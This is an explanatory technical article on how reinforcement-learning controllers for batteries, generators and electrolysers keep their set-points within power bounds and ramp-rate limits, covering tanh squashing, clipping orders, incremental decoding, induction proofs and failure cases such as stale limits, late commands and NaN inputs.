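# Keeping learned controllers within power and ramp-rate limits by construction

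## What are power bounds and ramp-rate limits, and how can a learned controller break them?

Batteries, generators and solar plants run under limits on their power. A power bound caps how much power a device may deliver or absorb at any moment. A ramp-rate limit caps how fast that power may change, usually as a percentage of the device's rated power per minute. The controller is the program that sets the power. Every few seconds or minutes, it reads measurements such as the energy left in a battery and the current electricity price. It then sends the device a set-point, which is the power in kilowatts it should deliver or absorb until the next reading.

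Engineers traditionally write the controller's rules by hand, or have it solve an optimisation problem at each step. Some now train a neural network to choose the set-points instead. Such a network can choose set-points outside the limits unless engineers add a way to enforce the limits.

### Where the limits come from

Power bounds come first from the hardware. A battery charges and discharges with direct current, and a converter (a cabinet of power electronics) changes between that and the grid's alternating current. The converter's components heat up as they carry current, and its rating is the most power they can handle continuously. A generator also has a maximum power, set by its engine or turbine and its windings, and often a minimum below which it cannot run stably.

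Contracts add further bounds. Amprion's *Netzanschlussvertrag*, the template agreement under which this German transmission operator connects large batteries, lists the battery's rated power separately from the agreed connection capacity, with separate values for drawing power and feeding it in. If part of the plant is out of service, the rated power is reduced in proportion. *Konzepte für die Betriebsweise netzneutraler Großbatteriespeicher* (2026), from the distribution operator N-ERGIE Netz, sets out one range of charging and discharging power for summer and another for winter. The controller has to respect whichever bound is tightest at the time.

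Ramp-rate limits have two different origins. One is wear in plants that burn fuel to raise steam. A 2012 study for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) traced rising maintenance costs to "cycling", meaning operation at varying load, including starts and stops. Each stop and start damages the boiler, steam lines and turbine through large thermal and pressure stresses. WECC, the body that coordinates grid reliability in western North America, also links temperature differences between components to fatigue damage.

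A battery has no boiler to slow it down, and its converter can change power far faster than grid operators want. Its ramp-rate limit is there to protect the grid, where generation and consumption have to match at every moment or the frequency drifts. German electricity trades in quarter-hour blocks, and a battery that follows its trades can jump to a new power the instant a block begins, while solar output climbs gradually through the same fifteen minutes. The energy may balance over the block even though the power is out of balance for most of it. The transmission operator 50Hertz estimates in *Batteriespeicher für Netz- und Systemdienlichkeit* (2025) that mismatched ramps could unbalance the German system by more than 4 GW in single quarter-hours by 2030. Amprion gives the same reason for its own limit and adds that the resulting frequency deviations use up balancing reserves unnecessarily.

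Solar plants raise a related problem, because a passing cloud can cut their output within minutes. Puerto Rico, an island grid with no large neighbour to draw power from, limits these changes strictly. The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA) document *Minimum Technical Requirements for Interconnection of Photovoltaic (PV) Facilities* (2024) allows a solar plant's output to rise or fall by at most 10% of its contracted capacity per minute, whatever the weather. Storage has to fill the gap when a cloud arrives, and for ramp control alone the plant must have enough to cover 30% of contracted capacity for at least 25 minutes. The same document caps output at the contracted maximum. Frequency emergencies override both limits, and the plant must then respond within a second.

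Ramp-rate limits for batteries in Germany vary more. Amprion allows 6% to 20% of rated power per minute when a battery follows a market schedule, recommends 10%, and requires 20% to 40% when the order comes from the grid operator. Amprion may tighten the limit within the permitted range at two working days' notice, without compensation. The German transmission operators repeated the 6% to 20% range in *Betriebliche Anforderungen an Batteriespeichersysteme mit Anschluss am Höchstspannungsnetz* (2026). N-ERGIE Netz permits at most 6%, and some distribution operators have proposed limits as low as 1%, according to Modo Energy's *How Flexible Connection Agreements Could Cut German Battery Revenues by 20%* (2026).

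Ramp-rate limits matter commercially. ESS News (2026) reported that a consultant at an industry conference presented a limit of 10% per minute as the realistic case, and 5% combined with a two-hour freeze on trading before delivery as too restrictive. An investor at the same event said a grid operator had revised a project's ramp-rate limit until the project could no longer find finance.

European rules already require grid operators to set ramp-rate limits for larger generators. On 8 July 2026, the European Commission published a draft revision (Europalov, 2026) that would formally bring storage into the generator code. The trade association Energy Storage Europe (2026) welcomed that change but asked for clarity on how the requirements apply while a battery is charging, discharging or switching between the two.

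### An example battery

Consider a battery that stores 2,000 kWh and has a converter that can charge or discharge it at up to 1,000 kW. Its controller sends a new set-point every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Positive set-points charge the battery and negative ones discharge it, so the power bounds are −1,000 and +1,000 kW. The connection agreement also sets a ramp-rate limit, which allows the set-point to change by at most 200 kW from one step to the next.

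A change of 200 kW in five minutes is 40 kW per minute, or 4% of rated power. This limit is strict but realistic. It is below the transmission operators' range, within N-ERGIE Netz's ceiling, and well above the 1% that some distribution operators want. The battery needs five steps to go from idle to full power, and ten steps, or 50 minutes, to go from full charging to full discharging. Under a 10% limit like Puerto Rico's, going from full charging to full discharging would take 20 minutes.

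The stored energy follows from the set-points. Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi (2026), in *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing*, model a battery as a reservoir with losses on the way in and on the way out. In kilowatt-hours, their equation becomes:

Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ + Δt · (ηᵢₙ · cₖ − dₖ / ηₒᵤₜ)

Here Eₖ is the energy stored at the start of step k, and Δt is the step length in hours (1/12 for a five-minute step). The charging power cₖ equals the set-point when the set-point is positive and is zero otherwise. The discharging power dₖ equals the magnitude of the set-point when the set-point is negative and is zero otherwise. The efficiencies ηᵢₙ and ηₒᵤₜ are between 0 and 1.

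If the charging and discharging efficiencies are both 0.95, five minutes of charging at full power draws 83.3 kWh from the grid and stores 79.2 kWh, which raises the state of charge (the stored energy as a share of capacity) by about 4 percentage points. Five minutes of discharging at full power delivers 83.3 kWh and removes 87.7 kWh from storage. Most studies of solar smoothing simplify by assuming constant efficiencies. Omidi and colleagues used measured values instead, because efficiency drops sharply when a converter runs below about 30% of its rating, and ignoring that drop would make the predicted state of charge less accurate.

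### How a controller learns, and why its output has no natural limit

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the controller receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the situation. For the example battery, these might include the state of charge, the previous set-point, the time of day and recent electricity prices. The policy, a function with adjustable weights and usually a neural network, turns the observation into an output. The simulator then computes what happens next and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the step went, such as the money earned in those five minutes. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs that led to more reward more likely.

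The algorithm counts later rewards too, since a battery emptied at noon has nothing left to sell at the evening peak. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor once for every step of delay. Omidi and colleagues set the factor at 0.999 with one-minute steps, so a reward four hours away still counts for about 79% of its value.

Real tasks can be larger than the battery example. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark suite that includes a task in which the policy runs a data centre's small power network over 288 five-minute steps. At each step, the policy receives 24 numbers and returns five that together schedule computing jobs, cooling, a battery, a diesel generator and the exchange with the main grid.

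A policy can only improve through exploration, which means sometimes trying new actions. For continuous quantities like power, the usual method is to draw the output at random from a bell curve centered on the network's current choice. Exploration is widest early in training, when that choice is nearly arbitrary because the network's weights start as random numbers.

The last layer of a typical network computes its raw output as a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and this sum has no upper limit. Random initial weights can make it large, and so can a draw from the far tail of the bell curve. Training does not remove the problem, because it fits the weights only to situations that came up in the simulator. If the electricity price spikes to ten times anything in the training data, or a faulty sensor reports nonsense, the raw output may take any value.

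If an engineer uses the controller's raw output directly as a set-point in megawatts, an output of 3.7 becomes a set-point of 3,700 kW for a 1,000 kW converter. The converter's own protection will probably prevent damage, but the battery's power will not match the set-point.

The ramp-rate limit is easier to break, and the violation is harder to notice. Raw outputs of 0.8 and then −0.7 are both well within the power bounds, but the step between them is 1,500 kW, seven and a half times what the connection agreement allows. The hardware can make that jump, and it will do so unless someone has set a ramp-rate limit downstream of the controller.

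### Four kinds of requirement

Power bounds and ramp-rate limits are the simplest requirements a grid operator or owner may place on a battery. Requirements differ in how much information it takes to tell whether a set-point is acceptable.

| Requirement | Example for the battery | What one must know to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Bound at one step | The set-point lies between −1,000 and +1,000 kW | The present set-point |
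| Bound on change between steps | The set-point lies within 200 kW of the previous one | The present and previous set-points |
| End-state requirement | The battery is half full at midnight | The present state of charge and every set-point until midnight |
| Network-wide limit | The battery and a neighbouring one together draw at most 1,500 kW through a shared line | What both batteries are doing at the same moment |

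The battery's energy limits belong in the first row, although they are in kilowatt-hours. At a 98% state of charge, the battery has room for another 40 kWh, so by the energy equation it can charge at no more than about 505 kW for the next five minutes. This bound changes from step to step, but the controller can calculate it from the current state of charge.

The midnight requirement is harder to tie to any single decision, because almost any set-point at six in the evening still allows the battery to be half full at midnight if later set-points compensate.

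Network-wide limits pose a similar difficulty, because devices that each stay within their own bounds can together break a shared limit. The example battery and its neighbour can each charge at 1,000 kW, well within their own bounds, and overload the line between them. Pan and colleagues include a task in which twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads share one distribution network. They count voltage violations and thermal overloads separately from violations of the devices' own limits. In *Betriebliche Anforderungen an Batteriespeichersysteme mit Anschluss am Höchstspannungsnetz*, the German transmission operators describe the problem at full scale. They warn that a few very large batteries close together could end up supplying most of the country's roughly 2 GW of secondary balancing reserve, and that the lines around them may not have the capacity to carry it.

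Engineers have two main ways to impose such requirements on a learned controller. They can add a penalty term that reduces the training reward whenever the policy breaks a limit, which discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. They can also use decoding, in which a fixed calculation between the network and the device turns any raw output into a set-point that obeys the limits. Omidi and colleagues used decoding for their battery's power, energy and ramp-rate limits.

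## How is a policy's output turned into a set-point that obeys both limits?

At every step, after the neural network runs, a few lines of arithmetic decode its raw output and the previous set-point into a new set-point. There are several ways to do this that all obey both limits, but the same raw output can hold the example battery's power steady under one and reduce it under another.

### Squashing the raw output

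The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, accepts any number and returns one strictly between −1 and 1. Its graph is an S-shaped curve through zero that flattens out on both sides: tanh(0.5) is 0.462, tanh(1.5) is 0.905 and tanh(3) is 0.995. If z is the raw output, squashing and scaling give:

a = tanh(z)

p = m + d · a

Here m is the middle of the power range and d is half its width. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the formula in this form for keeping a robot's commands within its motors' limits. For the example battery, m is 0 and d is 1,000 kW, so a raw output of 1.5 becomes 905 kW. A raw output of 40 becomes just under 1,000 kW, and p stays within the range for every value of z.

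*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used training algorithm with which bounding the output this way became standard. The algorithm applies tanh after the random draw it uses to explore, so the exploration noise is squashed too. Adding the noise after tanh could push the output outside the range.

Clipping can replace tanh. The robot-hand controller in *GOTT* (2026) clips each raw output to between −1 and 1 before scaling it. If the battery's controller did the same, any raw output above 1, such as 1.5, would become the full 1,000 kW.

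The range doesn't have to be symmetric around zero. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning under constraints, writes the scaling as:

p = p_min + ½ · (a + 1) · (p_max − p_min)

This is the same formula with m and d written out, and it is easier to read for a device that only works in one direction, such as an electrolyser, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The electrolyser in *A Statistical and Machine Learning Framework for Operational Threshold Detection* (2026) runs at 0 to 0.625 MW, and its set-point also comes from a scaled tanh. A raw output of zero therefore means half power, 312.5 kW. Bringing the power close to zero requires a strongly negative raw output, and even −3 leaves the electrolyser drawing about 1.5 kW, because tanh approaches −1 without reaching it.

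### The permitted interval

Squashing takes no account of the previous set-point, so on its own it does nothing for the ramp-rate limit. Call the previous set-point u_prev and the largest permitted change per step r, which is 200 kW for the example battery. The new set-point has to lie between p_min and p_max, and also between u_prev − r and u_prev + r. The permitted interval is the overlap of these two ranges, and it runs from L to U:

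L = max(p_min, u_prev − r)

U = min(p_max, u_prev + r)

If the battery was charging at 400 kW, the permitted interval is 200 to 600 kW. If it was charging at 900 kW, the interval is 700 to 1,000 kW, because the power limit cuts off the top of the ramp range.

Each further limit adds one term to the max and one to the min in the same two lines. Omidi and colleagues add a pair of terms for the energy stored in the battery. They let efficiency vary with power, so an exact bound would have the unknown power on both sides of the equation. To avoid this, they assume the highest efficiency for charging and the lowest for discharging. The resulting bound can be slightly tighter than necessary, but never too loose.

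Their ramp-rate limit applies to what the solar plant and the battery together send to the grid, so the permitted interval for the battery moves with the sunlight. If s is the present solar power and g_prev is the power sent to the grid one step earlier, the ramp-rate limit on the battery's set-point u becomes:

s − g_prev − r ≤ u ≤ s − g_prev + r

Suppose a 1,000 kW solar plant has a ramp-rate limit of 10% of capacity per minute and a controller that acts once a minute, so r is 100 kW. The plant and its battery were sending 700 kW to the grid when a cloud cut the solar power to 400 kW. The battery's set-point must then lie between −400 and −200 kW, which means it must discharge at 200 to 400 kW. Staying idle would break the ramp-rate limit, because power to the grid would fall by 300 kW in one minute.

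### Three ways to land inside the interval

In pseudocode, the three common decodings look like this:

```
a = tanh(z)                          # z is the raw output
L = max(p_min, u_prev - r)
U = min(p_max, u_prev + r)

# Rate clipping
p = p_min + (a + 1)/2 * (p_max - p_min)
u = min(U, max(L, p))

# Linear mapping
u = L + (a + 1)/2 * (U - L)

# Incremental decoding
u = min(p_max, max(p_min, u_prev + r*a))
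```

Rate clipping scales the squashed output to the full power range and then moves it to the nearest point in the permitted interval. With a previous set-point of 400 kW and a raw output of 1.5, the scaled value is 905 kW. This is above the interval, so the set-point becomes the interval's upper limit, 600 kW. The battery controller in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) scales and clips in the same way to stay within the battery's physical limits.

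Linear mapping scales the span from −1 to 1 directly to the permitted interval instead of the full power range, so −1 corresponds to L, 0 to the midpoint and +1 to U. The same raw output of 1.5 gives a set-point of 581 kW, about 95% of the way from 200 to 600 kW. Omidi and colleagues use this mapping for their solar battery.

Incremental decoding treats the network's output as a change in power. It multiplies the squashed output by r, adds the result to the previous set-point, and clips the sum to the power bounds. In the example, the change is 181 kW and the set-point is again 581 kW. The ramp-rate limit holds because the change is smaller than r before the clip, and the clip can only shrink it. The previous set-point is within the power bounds, so moving an out-of-range value back to the nearest bound brings it closer to the previous set-point.

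*GOTT* uses incremental decoding to control a robot arm and hand at ten commands a second. Each command can shift the base of the hand by at most 8 millimetres and turn it by at most 0.052 radians, or about 3 degrees. But for the finger joints, an output of 1 corresponds to the joint's full range of motion, so a finger command can go from one extreme to the other in a single step. Incremental decoding limits the ramp only if r is set to the ramp-rate limit.

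When the previous set-point is 400 kW, linear mapping and incremental decoding give the same result because the permitted interval is centred on that set-point. They differ near the power bounds, and rate clipping differs from both almost everywhere. The table gives the set-points, in kilowatts, for two raw outputs at three previous set-points.

| Previous set-point | Permitted interval | Raw output | Rate clipping | Linear mapping | Incremental decoding |
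|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −900 | −1,000 to −700 | 1.5 | −700 | −714 | −719 |
| −900 | −1,000 to −700 | 0 | −700 | −850 | −900 |
| 400 | 200 to 600 | 1.5 | 600 | 581 | 581 |
| 400 | 200 to 600 | 0 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 900 | 700 to 1,000 | 1.5 | 905 | 986 | 1,000 |
| 900 | 700 to 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 850 | 900 |

Under rate clipping, an output represents a target power level, and the battery moves to it as fast as the ramp-rate limit allows. If the battery starts at 400 kW and the network keeps returning 1.5, the set-points are 600, 800 and 905 kW, and then stay at 905 kW. An output of zero always means "go to idle". The drawback is that many outputs have the same effect, which affects training. From 400 kW, every raw output above about 0.69 gives 600 kW, and every one below about 0.20 gives 200 kW.

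Under incremental decoding, the policy's output determines how much the set-point changes at each step. Repeating an output of 1.5 gives set-points of 581, 762, 943 and then 1,000 kW, which is the power limit. An output of zero keeps the set-point at its current value.

Between −800 and 800 kW, linear mapping behaves like incremental decoding, and an output of zero holds the power constant. Closer to the power limits, an output of zero moves the power back towards that range. At 1,000 kW the permitted interval is 800 to 1,000 kW, so an output of zero gives 900 kW. Repeating it gives 850, then 825, and the set-points settle towards 800 kW, the highest power at which the interval is symmetric around the current set-point. A policy therefore has to learn to keep its output close to 1 to hold the battery at full power.

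Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, avoid this drift without a final clip. They too treat the output as a change, but scale it by the room left in the direction of travel. In the battery's terms:

u = u_prev + R · z / √(1 + z²)

If z is positive, R is the smaller of r and p_max − u_prev. If z is negative, R is the smaller of r and u_prev − p_min. The fraction is another squashing function, S-shaped like tanh, but it approaches −1 and 1 more slowly. At a previous set-point of 900 kW, R is 100 kW for an increase and 200 kW for a decrease. A raw output of 1.5 therefore gives 983 kW, and a raw output of zero keeps the power at 900 kW.

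Liao and colleagues prove that this formula obeys both limits for every raw output and every legal previous command. It does so because the change never exceeds either r or the remaining room. They also show that the formula can produce every value that clipping can, except the ends of the interval, which it only approaches. They built it for robot joints, which differ in speed. The hip joints of the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, can move 2.2 times as fast as its ankles, and an earlier method held every joint to the limit of the slowest. Calculating R separately for each joint removes that restriction, and the same would work for a controller that runs several batteries with different ramp-rate limits.

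With any of these decodings, the effect of an output depends on the previous set-point, so the policy needs that set-point among its observations. Liao and colleagues add it for this reason.

Engineers can also give the output a more specific meaning. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025), the output is a share between 0 and 1. When a microgrid (a small local power network) has more solar power than it needs, the output sets the share of the surplus that charges the battery, and the rest goes to the main grid. When it has too little, the output sets the share of the shortfall that the battery covers. The controller then clips the resulting battery power to the battery's limits. An output of 0.7 therefore charges the battery during a noon surplus and discharges it during an evening shortfall. This design also rules out some set-points that are within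 the limits. Because the battery can charge only from a surplus, the controller can never buy cheap electricity at night and store it.

### Why the interval is never empty

All of this assumes that the permitted interval exists, meaning that L is no greater than U. For a battery, induction shows that this is always true if p_min, p_max and r stay constant and the first set-point lies between p_min and p_max.

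If the previous set-point u_prev lies within the power bounds, the permitted interval [L, U] contains it and so is not empty. L is the larger of p_min and u_prev − r. Neither exceeds u_prev, because u_prev is within the power bounds and r is not negative, so L ≤ u_prev. By the same reasoning at the upper end, U ≥ u_prev.

Decoding then returns a new set-point u between L and U. Since L is at least p_min and U is at most p_max, u also lies within the power bounds. It becomes the previous set-point at the next step, so the same argument applies there and at every later step.

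If the bounds are fixed, repeating the last set-point is always allowed. If they move between steps, the last set-point may lie outside the new bounds, so an allowed set-point is no longer guaranteed. A battery's energy limits move between steps, and so does the solar battery's ramp range. This is why Omidi and colleagues can guarantee a non-empty interval only for a battery large enough for its site.

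### Does the order of the clips matter?

Many controllers clip to the power bounds and to the ramp range in separate steps, without calculating L and U. The two steps are sometimes in separate programs that different people wrote. If the two ranges overlap, clipping in either order gives the same result as a single clip to the permitted interval.

To see why, take a value x and apply both clips in either order. There are three cases:

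- If x lies in the permitted interval, it lies in both ranges, so neither clip changes it.
- If x lies above U, suppose first that U is the upper end of the range that comes first. The first clip then moves x to U, and the second leaves it there because U lies in both ranges. Suppose instead that U is the upper end of the range that comes second. After the first clip, x is still at least U, and the second clip moves it down to U.
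- If x lies below L, the same argument works upside down and gives L.

The order of the two clips matters only when the power range and the ramp range don't overlap. Suppose the example battery is charging at 400 kW when the grid operator cuts its charging limit to 100 kW, effective immediately. The power range is now −1,000 to 100 kW, and the ramp range is 200 to 600 kW. If the power clip comes last, the set-point is 100 kW, which obeys the new charging limit but changes the power by 300 kW, 100 kW more than the ramp-rate limit allows. If the ramp clip comes last, the set-point is 200 kW, which obeys the ramp-rate limit but exceeds the new charging limit by 100 kW.

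If the power and ramp-rate ranges don't overlap, clipping the output to one range and then the other gives a set-point that obeys only the second limit. It violates the first limit by the size of the gap between the ranges. The policy's raw output doesn't affect the result, because the first clip puts every value in the first range, and the second clip then moves it to the edge of the second range closest to the first.

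A single clip to L and U also determines which limit is broken when the two conflict, but the choice is implicit. When L is greater than U, the expression min(U, max(L, p)) always returns U. With the numbers above, L is 200 and U is 100, so the set-point is 100 kW, which meets the power bound but breaks the ramp-rate limit. The opposite can also happen. Suppose a generator running at 300 kW can change by 200 kW per step, and its minimum rises to 600 kW. L is then 600, from the power bound, and U is 500, from the ramp range. The expression returns 500 kW, which meets the ramp-rate limit but breaks the power bound. Swapping the min and the max would reverse both outcomes. An engineer who wants one limit always to take priority should therefore clip to each limit separately and apply that one last.

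### Different limits up and down

Some devices can reduce power faster than they can increase it, or the other way round. Pan and colleagues give each generator in their electricity-market task separate ramp-rate limits for the two directions. The permitted interval becomes:

L = max(p_min, u_prev − r_down)

U = min(p_max, u_prev + r_up)

The induction proof still holds when the upward and downward ramp-rate limits differ, because it only needs both to be zero or more. But if a generator can rise by 100 kW per step and fall by 300 kW, linear mapping turns an output of zero into a set-point 100 kW below the previous one, even far from the power bounds. A policy that keeps returning zero therefore steadily lowers the set-point. Incremental decoding avoids this if it multiplies positive outputs by r_up and negative ones by r_down.

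In another of their tasks, a single policy runs 54 generators on a test network with 118 nodes. It returns a preferred power for each generator, and a linear mapping places that preference inside the generator's permitted interval. The preference then shifts the generator's cost in an optimisation, which chooses the set-points by looking for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line. The generators follow the preferences where the network's other limits allow it.

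### One output for two devices

The power range can also be lopsided because different machines handle charging and discharging. In *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid*, Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues (2026) simulate a community of 1,000 households in Rockhampton, Australia, with solar panels, wind turbines, a battery, a diesel generator and hydrogen storage. An electrolyser makes the hydrogen, a tank holds up to 1,370 kg of it, and a fuel cell turns it back into electricity.

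Once an hour, the policy returns three numbers, one each for the battery, the diesel generator and the hydrogen system. The hydrogen output h lies between −1 and 1. Its sign selects the machine:

- If h is positive, the electrolyser runs and makes 3.90 · h kg of hydrogen per hour. At full output it draws about 200 kW.
- If h is negative, the fuel cell runs and uses 7.50 · |h| kg per hour. At full output it delivers about 150 kW.

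A clip then limits the flow to what the tank can accept or supply within the hour. An output of 0.8 would make 3.12 kg in that hour, so if the tank has room for only 2 kg, the clip reduces the flow to 2 kg per hour and the electrolyser draws about 103 kW.

One number controls both machines, so they cannot waste energy by running at the same time. The battery's single signed output likewise prevents it from charging and discharging at once. An optimisation program typically needs an extra yes-or-no variable to enforce this.

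Scaling each direction separately also ensures that an output of zero means zero power. If Atef and colleagues had mapped −1 to 1 linearly onto the whole range from −150 to 200 kW, an output of zero would have run the electrolyser at 25 kW. The drawback is that equal outputs in opposite directions correspond to different amounts of energy. An hour at 0.5 draws 100 kWh and makes 1.95 kg of hydrogen, while an hour at −0.5 uses 3.75 kg and delivers 75 kWh.

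The same policy output can produce different set-points in different states. For example, the diesel output is scaled to 180 kW during a grid outage, but at all other times the diesel set-point is zero whatever the policy outputs.

Atef and colleagues list no ramp-rate limit for the hydrogen system, so it can go from delivering 150 kW in one hour to drawing 200 kW in the next. One could easily add a limit by treating the electrolyser's draw as positive and the fuel cell's delivery as negative, setting p_min to −150 kW and p_max to 200 kW, and calculating the permitted interval as for the battery.

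### Minimum loads

Atef and colleagues also do not list a minimum load for either machine. Many real machines have one, which breaks the assumption that the permitted set-points form a single interval. For example, a diesel generator with a minimum of 30 kW and a maximum of 100 kW may run at 0 kW or anywhere from 30 to 100 kW, but not at 15 kW.

One solution is to round forbidden values to the nearest permitted one. Pan and colleagues offer this as an option for the diesel generator in their data-centre task. A command below half the minimum becomes zero, and one between half the minimum and the minimum becomes the minimum. With the 30 kW minimum above, a command of 10 kW becomes 0 and one of 20 kW becomes 30 kW.

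The alternative is to give the on/off decision its own output. Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping*, do this for a simulated steel plant. For each furnace, the policy returns a yes-or-no choice x and a number ρ between 0 and 1, and the power is:

P = x · [P_min + ρ · (P_max − P_min)]

The electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap, run at 45 to 75 MW, so a furnace that is on with ρ at 0.5 draws 60 MW. The casting machines' minimum and maximum are both 4 MW, so ρ has no effect on them. Before the policy chooses x, a fixed program removes the choices that would break the production rules, such as stopping a batch halfway. The plant's battery and hydrogen storage have no minimum load, and the same controller scales their outputs to ±100 MW and clips them. The hydrogen command lasts 15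 minutes, so its limits have to allow for the energy that will flow over the whole period.

A controller that obeys both a minimum load and a ramp-rate limit may be unable to start a generator. Consider a generator with a minimum load of 300 kW whose output may change by at most 200 kW per step. When it is off, it can reach at most 200 kW in the next step, which is below the minimum, so the only permitted set-point is zero and it stays off. To avoid this, engineers can give starts and stops a separate ramp-rate limit that is large enough to reach the minimum load in one step.

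## What exactly is guaranteed, and on what assumptions?

The decoding guarantees that the set-points stay within the limits. The battery's actual power is guaranteed to stay within them only if the battery, the communication link and the surrounding software behave as assumed in the arithmetic.

### The guarantee

Write θ for the network's weights, o for the observation and ε for the random exploration noise. Together they determine the raw output, which the decoding turns into the set-point uₖ for step k. The guarantee is that for every θ, o and ε, and at every step k:

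p_min ≤ uₖ ≤ p_max

|uₖ − uₖ₋₁| ≤ r

It rests on four conditions:

- The limits stay constant and the first set-point lies within the power bounds. If the limits move, each step must still have a non-empty permitted interval.
- The decoding uses the set-point that the controller actually sent one step earlier.
- The raw output is a number.
- Nothing changes the set-point after the decoding.

The earlier induction proves the guarantee and does not depend on the network's weights. The guarantee therefore holds even if the network is untrained, half-trained or its training failed. Engineers say that such a property holds by construction. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses the scaled tanh in this way and concludes that the command stays within its bounds for every state of the system.

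The guarantee also holds for unfamiliar inputs. If a price feed fails and reports a price of a million euros, the raw output may be 40 or −1,000, but the set-point will still be within the permitted interval. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of controllers for heating and ventilation, points out that a neural network returns an output even for a state that cannot physically occur, and cannot report that it failed to find a solution. Decoding brings that output within the limits but does not ensure that it is sensible.

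The guarantee depends on accurate readings from the sensors that feed the decoding. If the example battery is 98% full but a faulty meter reads 50%, the decoding allows charging at the full 1,000 kW, about twice what the battery can accept.

Exploration noise can't break the limits if it is added before the last squash or clip. In one of the training set-ups of Pan and colleagues, the program squashes the policy's average output with tanh and then adds the noise. With a squashed average of 0.95 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 40% of draws would exceed 1, so the simulator has to enforce the limits. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe an earlier method with the same problem. It replaced the average command with the nearest safe one and added noise, which could make the command unsafe again, so it had to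 repeat the replacement.

### Why testing cannot replace it

An engineer who skips the decoding and instead tests the trained policy over a simulated year cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, an average of about three violations a year, even if the test shows none. A year has 105,120 five-minute steps. If each step independently breaks a limit with probability q, the chance of a year with no violations is (1 − q)^105,120, which is 5% when q is about 3 in 105,120.

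Even that calculation assumes real conditions match the test. Pan and colleagues trained a policy to run 54 generators at the lowest cost, without building in the limits on power lines. Its rate of line overloads rose from 36% under ordinary conditions to 49% when they reduced the lines' ratings by 15%.

A controller's performance doesn't show how often it violates its limits, so violations must be counted separately. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated agent had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. The researchers trained it with and without a shield, a fixed program that blocks commands whose estimated risk is too high. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

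### When the stored limits are wrong

The decoding clips to the limits in the controller's memory, which may be out of date. A converter that overheats may lower its own maximum power, which engineers call derating. If the example battery's converter derates to 600 kW while the controller still stores a limit of 1,000 kW, a set-point of 900 kW produces only 600 kW. When the converter cools and its full rating returns, the battery's power jumps by 300 kW, which breaks the ramp-rate limit even though the set-point hasn't changed.

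Contractual limits change too, as with Amprion's ramp-rate limit and N-ERGIE Netz's seasonal power ranges, so somebody has to update the stored values.

An update can also leave no permitted interval. The clip function in NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, does not check for this and returns the upper limit without warning.

### When the device does not follow its command

So far, the decoding has started the ramp from the previous set-point. If the battery has not followed that set-point, the ramp starts from the wrong value.

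Suppose the battery is charging at 1,000 kW when its protection switches the converter off. The controller keeps sending 1,000 kW, so when the converter restarts, the battery goes from zero to 1,000 kW at once. A lost message can cause a smaller jump. If the battery is at 400 kW and misses a command for 600 kW, the next command may be for 800 kW. The battery would then jump by 400 kW, twice the permitted change.

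Using the measured power instead of the previous set-point solves both problems. After the restart, the measured power is zero, so the permitted interval runs from −200 to 200 kW. But the decoding then depends on the power meter, so a faulty reading can break the guarantee.

Small tracking errors matter less, and an engineer can allow for them. If the battery's power y always stays within e kilowatts of its set-point, then:

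|yₖ − yₖ₋₁| ≤ r + 2e

The factor of 2 covers the case where the battery is e below one set-point and e above the next. With an error of up to 10 kW, the actual power could change by up to 220 kW in a step. Lowering r to 180 kW in the decoding reduces the worst case to 200 kW, and narrowing the power range by 10 kW at each end keeps the actual power within its bounds.

Counting violations among the set-points would miss all of these problems, because every set-point is within the limits. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* recommends reporting violations in the same terms as the guarantee. An operator who promises a limit on power at the grid connection should therefore measure power there.

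### Late commands and jumps between them

The decoding limits the change per step, not per minute, so a late command can lead to a breach of the ramp-rate limit. If the command due at 12:05 arrives at 12:09 and the next one arrives on schedule at 12:10, the battery's power can change by 400 kW in about a minute. To prevent this, the program can calculate r from the time since the last command, so that a one-minute gap at 40 kW per minute permits a change of 40 kW. It should also cap r at 200 kW, because otherwise a missed command would permit a single jump of 400 kW at the following step.

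If the controller stops altogether, a battery that holds its last set-point stays within the ramp-rate limit, at least until it is full or empty. A battery that switches to zero instead violates the limit unless it ramps down gradually.

The example battery's agreement limits the change from one set-point to the next, but even when commands arrive on time, a converter can make a 200 kW change almost instantly. If the agreement instead limited the change to 40 kW in any minute, each such jump of more than 40 kW would break it. The usual remedy is a second, faster program that spreads each change over the five minutes between commands, for example by making a 200 kW change in 60 steps of about 3.3 kW.

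### Outputs that are not numbers

An undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, produces a special value called NaN ("not a number"). A broken sensor can also report NaN. Arithmetic on NaN gives NaN, so a single NaN among the observations usually makes the raw output NaN, and tanh of NaN is also NaN.

A clip may not catch it, because every comparison with NaN is false. NaN is neither above the upper limit nor below the lower one. In Python, the outcome depends on the order in which the programmer wrote the terms. With a permitted interval of 200 to 600 kW and a NaN for p, three versions of the same clip give three different results:

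| Clip as written in Python | Result when p is NaN |
|---|---|
| `min(U, max(L, p))` | 200 kW |
| `min(U, max(p, L))` | 600 kW |
| `min(max(p, L), U)` | NaN |

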